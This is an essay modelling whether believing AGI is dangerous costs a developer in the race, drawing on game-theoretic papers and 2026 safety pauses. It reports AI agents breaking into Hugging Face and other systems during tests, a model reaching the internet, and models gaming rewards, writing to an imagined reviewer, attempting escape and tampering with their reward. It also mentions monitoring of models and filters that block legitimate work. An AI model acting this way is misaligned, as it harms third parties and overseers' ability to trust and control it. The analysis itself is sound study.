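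A failure rate per task also differs from the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose an AGI gets 1,000 opportunities to do something catastrophic and has an independent 0.4 percent chance of taking each one. The chance that it takes at least one is 98 percent. To bring that below 10 percent, the rate would have to be under about 1 in 9,500. But most failures in tests are far from catastrophic, and real failures may not be independent. If an AGI either has dangerous aims or doesn't, its average failure rate on small tasks may be weak evidence of which is true.

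Finally, all these measurements come from existing models, while q describes a system nobody has built. A method that works on today's models may fail on one that understands its training better than its trainers do.

### How much of the danger care has to remove

Even a poor estimate can be enough, because care sometimes has to improve safety only a little. The project in the earlier example, which is one of four equals and slows by 20 percent, breaks even if q rises by a factor of 1.19. The table expresses this rise as a share of the danger, which is the chance that the AGI is not friendly.

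| q without care | q needed to break even | Share of the danger that care must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 50% | 59% | 19% |
| 80% | 95% | 75% |

If q is 50 percent without care, care that slows the project by 20 percent still helps as long as it removes about a fifth of the danger. A method that removes 97 percent of failures in tests could therefore lose four fifths of its effect when applied to a real AGI and still be worth using. If q is already 80 percent, the method would have to keep more than three quarters of its effect, and the evidence from tests can't support that much confidence.

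People who disagree about AI safety disagree about both numbers in this calculation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks developers can make the risk very small with the right choices.

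The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make things much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts that running a company very well, with moderate caution, will be enough for superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Several reviewers for the Future of Life Institute share his doubts, objecting that the methods companies rely on to look inside models or read their reasoning can only detect problems, not prevent them. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

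Today's failure rates can't settle this, since both sides agree that safeguards mostly work on current systems but disagree about whether the same kind of work will succeed with much more capable ones.

Amodei's view is the most favourable to the belief, because on that view the danger is large without care and small with it. Mowshowitz's is less favourable, but if q is only 5 percent without care, removing 1 percent of the danger is enough to break even. The belief lowers the chance of being first and friendly if the care a single company can take does almost nothing, or if the ordinary engineering every competent company does anyway is nearly enough on its own.

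## Estimating what care costs in the race

The earlier examples assumed that care slows a project by 20 percent. That estimate can now be based on some evidence, because in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work for safety and said roughly for how long. How much an interruption lowers P depends on how far ahead the company was. Safety work can also set a company back without a pause, by using up computing power or making its models less capable.

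### The interruptions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes what it stopped afterwards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into real computer systems during tests. It lists its responses, along with precautions from earlier in the year, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies restricted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes.

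| 2026 | Company | What it interrupted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Threw away recent training of its model Mythos Preview | 3 days of training |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks its models practise on | About a month |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 10 days to about 6 weeks |
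| August | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training its next model | 6 weeks |

*Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date when OpenAI's longer hold ended. OpenAI did not say when the hold began. The run was still waiting on August 18, so the hold lasted at least ten days. If it began after the break-in, it lasted at most about six weeks.

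The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It lasted 11 days, the Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Scripps News reported the six-week delay in November.

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that the Wall Street Journal said was planned for October. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for a new version. Holding back a release costs a company sales, but its researchers can keep developing the model.

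The lengths in the table overstate how much progress the companies lost, because other work continued. During OpenAI's August pause, the company kept running smaller training runs, other research and customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's freeze in April stopped changes to its training tasks but not training itself. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, points out that neither company came close to the full halt that campaigners want.

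The table omits other expenses and delays. OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on September 1 it was still holding back some small experimental runs. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, stopped work on most new features, and took some researchers off training. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. OpenAI's spending on computing power to investigate the break-in was trivial by comparison, probably between $4 million and $15 million, according to experts who spoke to Fortune.

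The most useful figure would be how long each company's next model was delayed, but the companies' accounts don't give it. Release dates are a poor substitute. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 just after its August pauses, but according to the LessWrong post, the model had probably finished training some time before.

### How much of the delay comes from belief

A company that had never worried about catastrophe would also have reacted to the Hugging Face break-in, because its agents had attacked another business and it would have faced angry customers and possibly lawsuits. The belief that AGI is dangerous therefore did not cause all of the lost time.

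The belief shows more clearly in precautions a company takes before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August because early evidence suggested the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Astra had taken no part in the break-in, and OpenAI was applying a threshold it had already written into its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

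Anthropic's actions in February and April also came before the July incidents. In February its staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and piling up caveats to win a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. In April it rebuilt its system for checking training tasks because it was producing them faster than it could inspect them. A company that didn't believe AGI was dangerous might have done some of this as ordinary quality control.

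Early care can also save time later if it prevents an incident that would have forced a pause. Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented worse incidents, but some incidents still happened, partly because the company had paid too little attention to tests run by outside partners. As a result, it spent time on precautions in the spring and lost more time in the summer. OpenAI took precautions in August but still had to pause in September.

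In these cases, it is hard to separate the effect of believing that AGI is dangerous from the reaction to an incident. OpenAI could have closed the hole that its agents used and resumed training within days. It stopped for two weeks, perhaps because of what its leaders inferred about future models from the break-in. Attributing every pause to the belief overestimates the delay it causes, and counting only the precautions taken before an incident probably underestimates it.

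### How short the leads are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rises by about 15 points a year. A company that loses two full weeks therefore ends up about 0.6 points lower than it otherwise would, and one that loses six weeks about 1.7 points lower.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. At the usual rate of progress, a two-point gain takes about seven weeks. Leads of this size are normal, since the record-holder changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026 and the median record lasted about seven weeks.

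A two-week delay would use up less than a third of such a lead, and a six-week delay most of it. But the index is too imprecise to show what a two-week delay did. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as new results come in, and it had put Astra at 167 in September. The scores are also rounded, so 166 and 164 could be anywhere from one to three points apart.

Who is ahead also depends on the kind of work. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. If the first AGI comes from AI systems that do AI research, software engineering scores may better indicate who is winning.

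The leading developers were just as close in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the Anthropic and OpenAI models as the top two on Epoch's index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place from Carbon on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

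A long delay, though, can leave a developer far behind. GPT-5.2 was the second-best model in the world when OpenAI released it in December 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now ranks it 44th, with a score of 155, while the top model has 173. A company that had stopped at GPT-5.2 would be more than a year behind.

All these figures describe models that customers or testers can use. The race to AGI depends on what companies have in their laboratories, where the leads could be longer or shorter. In August, for example, OpenAI was preparing training runs for later versions of Astra that nobody outside the company could test.

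### What safety takes from performance

A company can lose ground without pausing development if its safety measures make its models perform worse. Researchers call this loss of performance the alignment tax. The term dates from early work on training language models with human feedback, when researchers worried that a model trained to behave well would do worse on ordinary tests.

The most concrete figure from 2026 is for monitoring. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models while they practise with tools, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

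How much monitoring slows a company depends on how much of its research computing goes to running such models. If half does, monitoring adds 10 percent to the total computing needed. Gan assumes that a company needs four times the computing power to double its pace. On that assumption, a company with a fixed supply would slow by about 5 percent, or by about 9 percent if all its research computing needed monitoring.

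There is less evidence that safety training makes models less capable. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added security systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach these systems in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Astra also scored four points higher than Sol on Epoch's index. However, OpenAI has no version of Astra trained without the safety work, and such a version might have been even more capable.

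Some safety work probably makes models more useful. During its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of its training tasks. Some rewarded cheating, and others were broken, which matters because a model learns little from a broken task. To find out what careless training would do, the company trained a model on 80 real tasks that its checks had marked as open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward, so few customers would want to give it access to their computers.

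GPT-6.2 Astra is a milder example of bad behavior causing a commercial problem. Mowshowitz found that most feedback on it was negative. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than it was asked to do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had more to do to make its new models pleasant to work with. Astra replaced a model that OpenAI had held back partly because it didn't reliably stay within its instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

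Filters that block dangerous requests annoy customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. This problem seems to be shrinking. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor. Anthropic also says the new model's safeguards are just as robust (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). The company sells the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5.2, to organisations it has vetted. Because these filters leave the model's capability intact, they reduce a company's sales more than they slow its research.

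### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic's position shows that worrying about AGI doesn't always leave a developer far behind. Its best model was two points from the top of Epoch's index in September and in the top two in November. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Reports of OpenAI's revenue ranged from a little over $40 billion in August to nearly $70 billion in late September, so it isn't clear which company was earning more. Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors on November 10, according to its *Announcements*.

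This contradicts the strongest form of Legg's prediction, in which a cautious team has little hope of keeping up. But it is weak evidence of how much caution slows a developer down. Anthropic may have stayed near the front by taking less care, which it was free to do after dropping its pledge to pause. Its public stance may also have attracted talented people who worry about AGI, and their work could have made up for the time lost to caution. Or it may have been lucky, which is plausible in an industry where a record typically lasts seven weeks.

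Anthropic's case is also well known because the company succeeded. Worried people who never built a large model, like the researchers at the Singularity Institute, don't appear on any index. OpenAI interrupted its own work in the same summer, so Anthropic's position in the autumn doesn't show what would have happened if it alone had slowed down.

### A worked estimate

The figures above allow a rough calculation of how far P falls. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning together lasted 25 days. A 5 percent slowdown from monitoring adds another 18 days over a year, bringing the total to about six weeks a year. This estimate is too high because it treats partial pauses as complete ones and attributes all of them to the belief, but it also leaves out the engineers and researchers who moved to other work.

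Suppose that the front-runner is seven weeks ahead of the second project and a year ahead of the third, and that only one of the three takes care. Under Gan's rule, in which a year's head start multiplies a project's odds against a rival by about 2.5, the results are:

| Who takes care, and for how long | P without care | P with care | Factor by which q must rise | Share of the danger that care must remove if q was 50% |
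|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-runner, one year | 43.8% | 41.2% | 1.06 | 6% |
| Third project, one year | 17.5% | 16.0% | 1.09 | 9% |
| Front-runner, three years | 43.8% | 36.2% | 1.21 | 21% |
| Third project, three years | 17.5% | 13.4% | 1.31 | 31% |

If the belief causes only half the lost time, q has to rise by a factor of 1.03 for the front-runner and 1.04 for the third project in the first year. The third project needs the larger increase throughout, as the (1 − P) rule predicts.

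Care sets a project back more in a longer race because the six weeks lost each year add up. In the constant-chance race, no project can build a lead or use one up, so the losses don't accumulate. Losing six weeks a year there means q must rise by a factor of 1.07 for the front-runner and 1.11 for the third project, however long the race lasts.

If everyone's finishing date is fixed, however, the third project has no chance with or without care. The front-runner can lose six weeks to care over one year and still finish a week ahead of its nearest rival, but over three years it would lose 18 weeks and no longer finish first.

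## What changes when rivals respond

The last estimate assumed that rivals keep the same speed when one project takes more care. They may instead slow down too, or try to exploit the delay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rational teams would react to one another. Shulman had described the trade-off five years earlier, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay.

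### The model

Several teams race to build the first AGI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AGI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so s equals q, the chance that the AGI is friendly if it comes first.

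The size of μ determines how much skipping precautions improves a team's chance of winning. Skipping all of them adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than that, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, a team with no precautions beats any rival whose safety level is above 0.1, however capable the rival is.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds a friendly AGI, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

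At e = 1, a team therefore gets 1 if it is first and its AGI is friendly, and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is P × q, the chance of being first and friendly. The LessWrong commenter who saw no prize for second place took this attitude. A team with lower enmity also gives some weight to a friendly AGI built by somebody else.

### When no team knows its capability

Armstrong and colleagues first considered the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the Nash equilibrium, all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

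To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s instead of s(1 − e), a gain of se, so the expected benefit is εse/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives

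s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 percent chance that its AGI is friendly, so its chance of being first and friendly is 25 percent. With four teams, safety falls to 0.25 and each team's chance of being first and friendly falls to about 6 percent. Teams choose less safety because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about how dangerous its AGI would be if it won.

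Whether extra care helps a single team depends on μ. The table gives one team's chance of being first and friendly when its only rival stays at a safety level of 0.5.

| μ | Safety 0.4 | Safety 0.5 | Safety 0.6 | Safety 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 23.8% | 25.0% | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 28.5% | 38.3% |

Raising safety from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies q by 1.2 at every value of μ. At μ = 4, P falls only from 50 to 48 percent, so Pq rises. At μ = 1, P falls to 41 percent and Pq falls slightly. At μ = 0.4, P falls to 28 percent, and the team would do better to cut its precautions.

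Nobody has measured μ for AI companies. Low values of μ are more realistic if making an AGI safe takes much longer than the roughly seven weeks that usually separate the leading companies.

### When teams know who is ahead

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1) in equilibrium, again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is half the team's capability. More capable teams take more care because they are more likely to win anyway.

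If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To draw level, the follower has to choose a safety level of s − Δ, which is also the probability that its AGI would succeed. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, so overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. When e = 1, the leader can give up its whole lead for safety, but no more.

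The formulas in the paper give these chances that the first AGI causes a disaster in a race between two teams:

| | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when no one knows any team's capabilities. If teams know how capable the others are, a leader with a small lead has to cut its precautions to stay in front.

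This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied races in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. They also found that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, and that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart.

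### A team that overstates the danger

Every team in the 2013 model knows the true risk, but the model can also show what happens if one team overestimates it. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and one of them overestimates the risk of disaster by 25 percent. At a safety level of 0.6, for example, the true risk is 40 percent, but that team thinks it is 50 percent.

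The believer thinks an AGI built at safety level s has a 1 − 1.25(1 − s) chance of being friendly, which equals 1.25(s − 0.2). It therefore maximises P × (s − 0.2) instead of P × s. If the rival stays at 0.5, P is (1.5 − s)²/2 for any safety level of 0.5 or more, and the believer chooses a level of 0.63. This makes its AGI more likely to be friendly but lowers its chance of winning to 38 percent. Its true chance of being first and friendly falls from 25 to 23.8 percent. Any move away from 0.5 would have lowered that chance, because 0.5 is the best reply to a rival at 0.5.

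Suppose the rival knows about the belief and adjusts its safety level, and the believer expects this. If the believer's safety level is b and the rival's is r, the believer's best choice is b = (1.4 + r)/3. The rival's is r = 1/k − k/2, where k = 1 − b + r. Both conditions hold when b is about 0.67 and r is about 0.60. The believer's chance of being first and friendly rises to about 29 percent, and the rival's to about 34 percent.

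The same method works for other errors:

| What one team believes | Its chance if the rival stays at 0.5 | Its chance if the rival adjusts | Rival's chance if the rival adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates the risk by 25% | 23.1% | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Knows the true risk | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Overstates the risk by 25% | 23.8% | 29.2% | 33.9% |
| Thinks the risk is twice as high | 18.5% | 32.7% | 49.3% |

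If the rival doesn't react to what a team believes, overestimating or underestimating the danger of AGI lowers the team's chance of building the first and friendly one. If the rival does react, a team known to overestimate the danger has a better chance than one that judges it correctly, and a team known to underestimate it has a worse chance.

The exaggeration helps because it makes the believer's care credible. A team that knew the true risk could announce a safety level of 0.67, but once the rival had settled at 0.60, the team would do better to drop quietly to about 0.56. A rival that expected this would not have become so careful. The believer would stay at 0.67 because it thinks that level is right. Anthropic's old pledge to pause had the same weakness as the announcement, because the company could revise it.

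Believing that AGI is dangerous no longer helps the leader if every team knows every team's capability. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Whatever the leader believes, it can't choose a safety level above 0.3 and still win, because the follower would overtake it. The follower's beliefs matter more. A follower that overstates the risk by 25 percent is sure that an AGI built at a safety level of 0.2 or less would cause a disaster. It won't go that low to win, so the leader can raise its own safety level to 0.5. The follower's belief therefore raises the leader's chance of being first and friendly from 30 to 50 percent, while the follower still loses.

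### Why rivals might take more care

When the believer takes more care, its rival becomes more likely to win, so the rival has more to lose from building a dangerous AGI and less to gain from extra speed. The same is true in the constant-chance race, where a project gains less from extra speed as P grows.

The rival benefits more than the believer because it remains the less careful of the two. In the example with a 25 percent exaggeration, the rival wins 56 percent of the time. The world also benefits, because the chance that the first AGI is friendly, whoever builds it, rises from 50 to about 63 percent. A believer with low enmity would count that as a further gain, but one with e = 1 would care only about its own chance of building a friendly AGI first, which rises from 25 to 29 percent.

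There is some evidence that people respond to each other in this way. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were much more likely to choose the safe option after their rival had done so. But they played in pairs, and the effect should be weaker with more rivals. If one of four equal projects slows by 20 percent in the constant-chance race, each rival's chance of finishing first rises only from 25 to 26.3 percent, so the rivals have little reason to change their behaviour.

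In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the believer's advantage soon disappears as the number of teams grows. The table gives the chance that one team that overstates the risk by 25 percent will build the first AGI and make it friendly, with μ = 1 and e = 1 as before.

| Number of teams | If it knew the true risk | Rivals don't react | Rivals react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
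| 3 | 11.1% | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

With four teams, the exaggeration hurts the believer even if its rivals react. They react less, and the believer also raises its safety too far, from 0.25 to 0.42. A smaller visible increase, to 0.32, would still help a little, giving the team about a 6.4 percent chance of building the first and friendly AGI.

Gan gives another reason to doubt that rivals will slow down much. In Gan's model, the winner receives a prize, and every company also has a stake in the industry that it keeps as long as there is no catastrophe. When one of N equal companies slows down slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as the stake. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two companies, any prize is large enough for the rival to slow down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times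 the stake, and with four, more than eight times.

Gan's main example has three companies and a prize of exactly three times the stake, so rivals ignore a small slowdown. They react only weakly to a large one. If one company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to research from 50 to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs only to 46 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, but Gan's equations imply that the careful company's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 20 percent. The chance that it wins and there is no catastrophe therefore drops from about 8 to about 6 percent, even though its rivals slow down too.

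If the company cuts research more drastically, to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the level that would be best for the three companies together, its rivals reduce theirs to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. But the company's own chance of winning is only about 1 percent.

A developer can improve its chance by being visibly careful if it has one main rival, and that rival notices, believes the care will last and has a lot to lose. With several rivals, the developer should expect to recover only part of the chance it loses by being careful.

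### What the 2013 model leaves out

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate that the firms can't change, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if they are only a little ahead of safety research, but both race if they are too far ahead. One plausible reason is that a pause has to last longer when safety research has more to catch up on. On this account, belief in danger does more good early in the race, while a pause can still be short.

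Armstrong and colleagues also leave out luck after the teams' capabilities are set. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a race between two countries in which, as in Gan's model, a lead improves the frontrunner's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. A leader in such a race can spend a little too long on care and still have a chance of winning.

A team's capability in the 2013 model depends on chance, but real companies can buy more. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When the players disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, an outsider can choose which one to help with cheaper computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one player thinks safety is trivially easy, helping the more worried player makes a disaster less likely. If the players disagree only moderately, helping the less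 worried one can be better.

A careful project that grows stronger can frighten its rival into taking fewer precautions. When players differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the more worried one may lead the other to cut its precautions, and the worried player may be unable to make up for this. But a rival can respond to a careful developer's caution by taking more care itself. These results come from computer calculations for many sets of assumptions rather than from a proof.

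In that paper's model, safety and performance can also go together. For example, customers are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that performs well but crashes, so a manufacturer has to provide both. In the 2013 model, by contrast, every precaution lowers a team's score. Some real safety work, such as Anthropic's checks on its training tasks, probably improves performance.

Teams in the 2013 model also learn nothing from one another. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a large advantage from being first can make firms release potentially unsafe AI products too early, but that a firm may also wait in order to learn from its rivals' risky experiments. A developer that can learn how to avoid a disaster from a rival's smaller accidents loses less by spending time on care. It can't learn this way if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

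### Racing for an AGI that is expected to do harm

In the 2013 model, a team with any enmity toward its rival prefers winning to letting an equally careful rival win. Its expected payoff from winning is also never negative, since even a disaster is worth 0. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, reaching AGI can have a negative expected value.

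As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. In the model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI until the market reaches a critical size, where the danger starts to outweigh the benefits. Beyond that size, a firm should expect to lose, but it races anyway.

A firm may prefer that nobody build AGI and still do better by racing if it can't stop the others. Suppose five equally careful firms are racing, a friendly AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If an AGI has a 40 percent chance of being friendly and otherwise causes a catastrophe, building it has an expected value of −20 for the winner. A firm that drops out while the others continue still faces a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −60. Staying in gives it a one in five chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff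 to −52.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation, the "suicide region", in which competition drives firms to deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Believing that AGI is dangerous may therefore not slow a developer down. UChicago Harris suggests this helps explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. A rule that bound all developers would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

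When each firm has more money or computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. It also becomes more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical market size, but with fewer firms it can become safer, because developers can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the danger if only a few firms are in the race.

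## What happens if every developer holds the belief

If only one developer takes care, its rivals gain an advantage. The LessWrong commenter hoped that if everyone held the belief, nobody would fall behind. In the constant-chance race, this is right if all projects slow by the same percentage, because P then stays the same and any rise in q is a gain. But models of rational developers differ on whether a shared belief would slow the developers down.

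### When every team overstates the danger

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a shared belief works as the commenter hoped. In the earlier example of two teams that don't know their capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1, each team has a 25 percent chance of building the first AGI and making it friendly if both know the true risk.

If both teams overstate the risk by 25 percent, each maximises P × (s − 0.2) instead of P × s, which raises the equilibrium safety level from 0.5 to 0.7. The teams are still evenly matched, so P stays at 50 percent, and each team's chance of being first and friendly rises to 35 percent.

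Each team is now more careful than would be best for it, given what its rival does. But it gains more from its rival's extra care than it loses through its own. The benefit of sharing the belief is larger with more teams:

| Number of teams | All know the true risk | One overstates it by 25%, and rivals react | All overstate it by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 17.8% |
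| 4 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% |

With four teams, believing that the risk is twice as high as it is lowers a team's chance of building the first and friendly AGI if no other team believes it, but nearly doubles every team's chance if they all do. If there are two teams and both believe it, both choose complete safety and each has a 50 percent chance. The exaggeration looks harmless here because the model includes only who comes first and whether the AGI is friendly, and leaves out the harm from years of delay.

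In this race, teams have little reason to drop a shared belief in the danger, and none if they can see what the others believe. If one of the two teams corrects its estimate of the risk without the other knowing, its best safety level falls from 0.7 to 0.62. Its chance of building the first and friendly AGI rises only from 35 to 35.8 percent, while its rival's falls to about 30 percent. If the rival finds out and adjusts, the team that changed its mind ends up with a 33.9 percent chance, less than it started with.

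### A catastrophe that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper that describes the "suicide region", is much gloomier. It argues that when a catastrophe would strike every player equally, its size doesn't affect whether a player tries to deploy AGI first.

The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let V be the value of a friendly AGI, q the chance that the AGI is friendly, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. If the AGI is friendly, the player who comes second receives a share S of its value. The player who deploys first can expect

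(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I,

and the player who lets the other go first can expect

SqV − (1 − q)D.

Both lines contain the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves (1 − 2S)qV − I. Going first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)q), however large D is.

For example, suppose V is 100, I is 10, q is 50 percent and the loser gets nothing. If D is 300, the player who goes first expects to lose 110, and the one who waits expects to lose 150. If D is 3,000, the expected losses are 1,460 and 1,500. Going first is better by 40 in both cases, although both players would prefer that nobody deploy the AGI.

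A larger D does make players act against their own interests more often. In the suicide region, going first is better than waiting but has a negative expected value. This region covers values of V from 20 to 320 when D is 300, and from 20 to 3,020 when D is 3,000.

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster also strikes everyone, yet a shared belief in danger helps. This is because teams in that model choose how careful to be, and a team's care lowers the risk from its own AGI. Players in *Strategic Preemption* instead choose whether to go first with an AGI that is equally dangerous whoever deploys it.

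D matters again when a player can give up some speed for safety. Suppose that, in the example, being more careful raises a player's q from 50 to 60 percent but lowers its chance of being first from 50 to 40 percent, while the rival's q stays at 50 percent. If D is zero, the player's expected payoff is 20 either way. If D is 300, being more careful raises the payoff from −130 to −118, and if D is 3,000, it raises the payoff from −1,480 to −1,360. Developers who share a belief in danger may therefore all become more careful, even though none of them is willing to let another go first.

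The belief can also speed up the race if each developer trusts itself more than its rivals. The advantage of going first, again with nothing for the loser, then becomes

q(own)V − I + D × (q(own) − q(rival)).

*Strategic Preemption* calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being friendly and its rival's has 50 percent, going first is better by 80 when D is 300 and by 350 when D is 3,000. The more such a player fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to win. Two rivals can each believe that their own AGI is more likely to be friendly, though at most one can be right. The paper gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who have justified developing AI by saying they care more about safety than others do.

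For the same reason, a smaller AI disaster probably would not end the race, according to the paper. Such a "warning shot" might persuade everyone that D is larger, but D either cancels out or adds to the saviour premium. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner, who found that people who expect extinction become more impatient and invest less in preventing it.

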